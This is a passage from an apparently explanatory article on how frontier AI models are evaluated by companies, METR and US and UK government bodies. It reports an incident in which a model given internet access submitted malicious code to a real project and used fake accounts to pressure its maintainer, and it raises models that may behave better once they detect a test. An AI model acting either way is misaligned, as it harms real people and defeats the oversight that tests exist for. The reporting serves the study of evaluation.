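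AI can partly make up for the staff shortage. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues unusually high usage limits so they could analyse a huge number of transcripts quickly, and Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged. But a model that reads another model's transcripts may share its blind spots, as the panels of AI judges did, so people still need to read a sample themselves.

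Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need not only access but also expertise suited to each system and methods that others can repeat. Repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The software around a model also affects how well it performs, so a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one.

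An evaluator inside one company can't see unreleased work elsewhere, so a clean report from Anthropic gives a policymaker little information about the industry's most dangerous model. METR partly addressed this in a pilot exercise early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risks from agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. An evaluator who visits several developers can compare them and notice a hazard they share. But participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have stayed out.

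### Government evaluators

A government could make participation compulsory, but the American arrangement is voluntary so far. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center's evaluators can test models before release and work in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). They may learn things a company wouldn't show a nonprofit, but they may not be able to tell the public.

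The rules for these reviews are also secret. In June Trump gave officials until 1 August to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when officials presented the framework to leading companies on 4 August, the White House had no plans to publish it. Smaller developers complained, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Companies that weren't at the presentation could hardly judge whether to volunteer for a review whose rules they hadn't seen, and an outsider who hears that a model passed can't tell how hard the test was.

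Secrecy is reasonable when a test shows how to attack a power grid, but the government has its own interest in the result. A finding that American models are safe suits its existing policy, and a finding that they are dangerous might help officials who wanted more control over a company. A policymaker outside the administration, such as a member of Congress, should therefore treat these tests as signals from another sender and ask for the methods as well as the results.

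The UK institute has published more, including an account of one of its own tests that went wrong. It gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a hacking exercise, with the usual safeguards switched off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained the project.

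The institute had left the internet connection on, so it might prefer to stress the model's conduct, while Anthropic might prefer to stress the test conditions. Each published an analysis in October, and they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's training might have improved, or the newer models might have been better at noticing that they were being tested. Further tests can separate these explanations only if the models can't tell the tests from real work.
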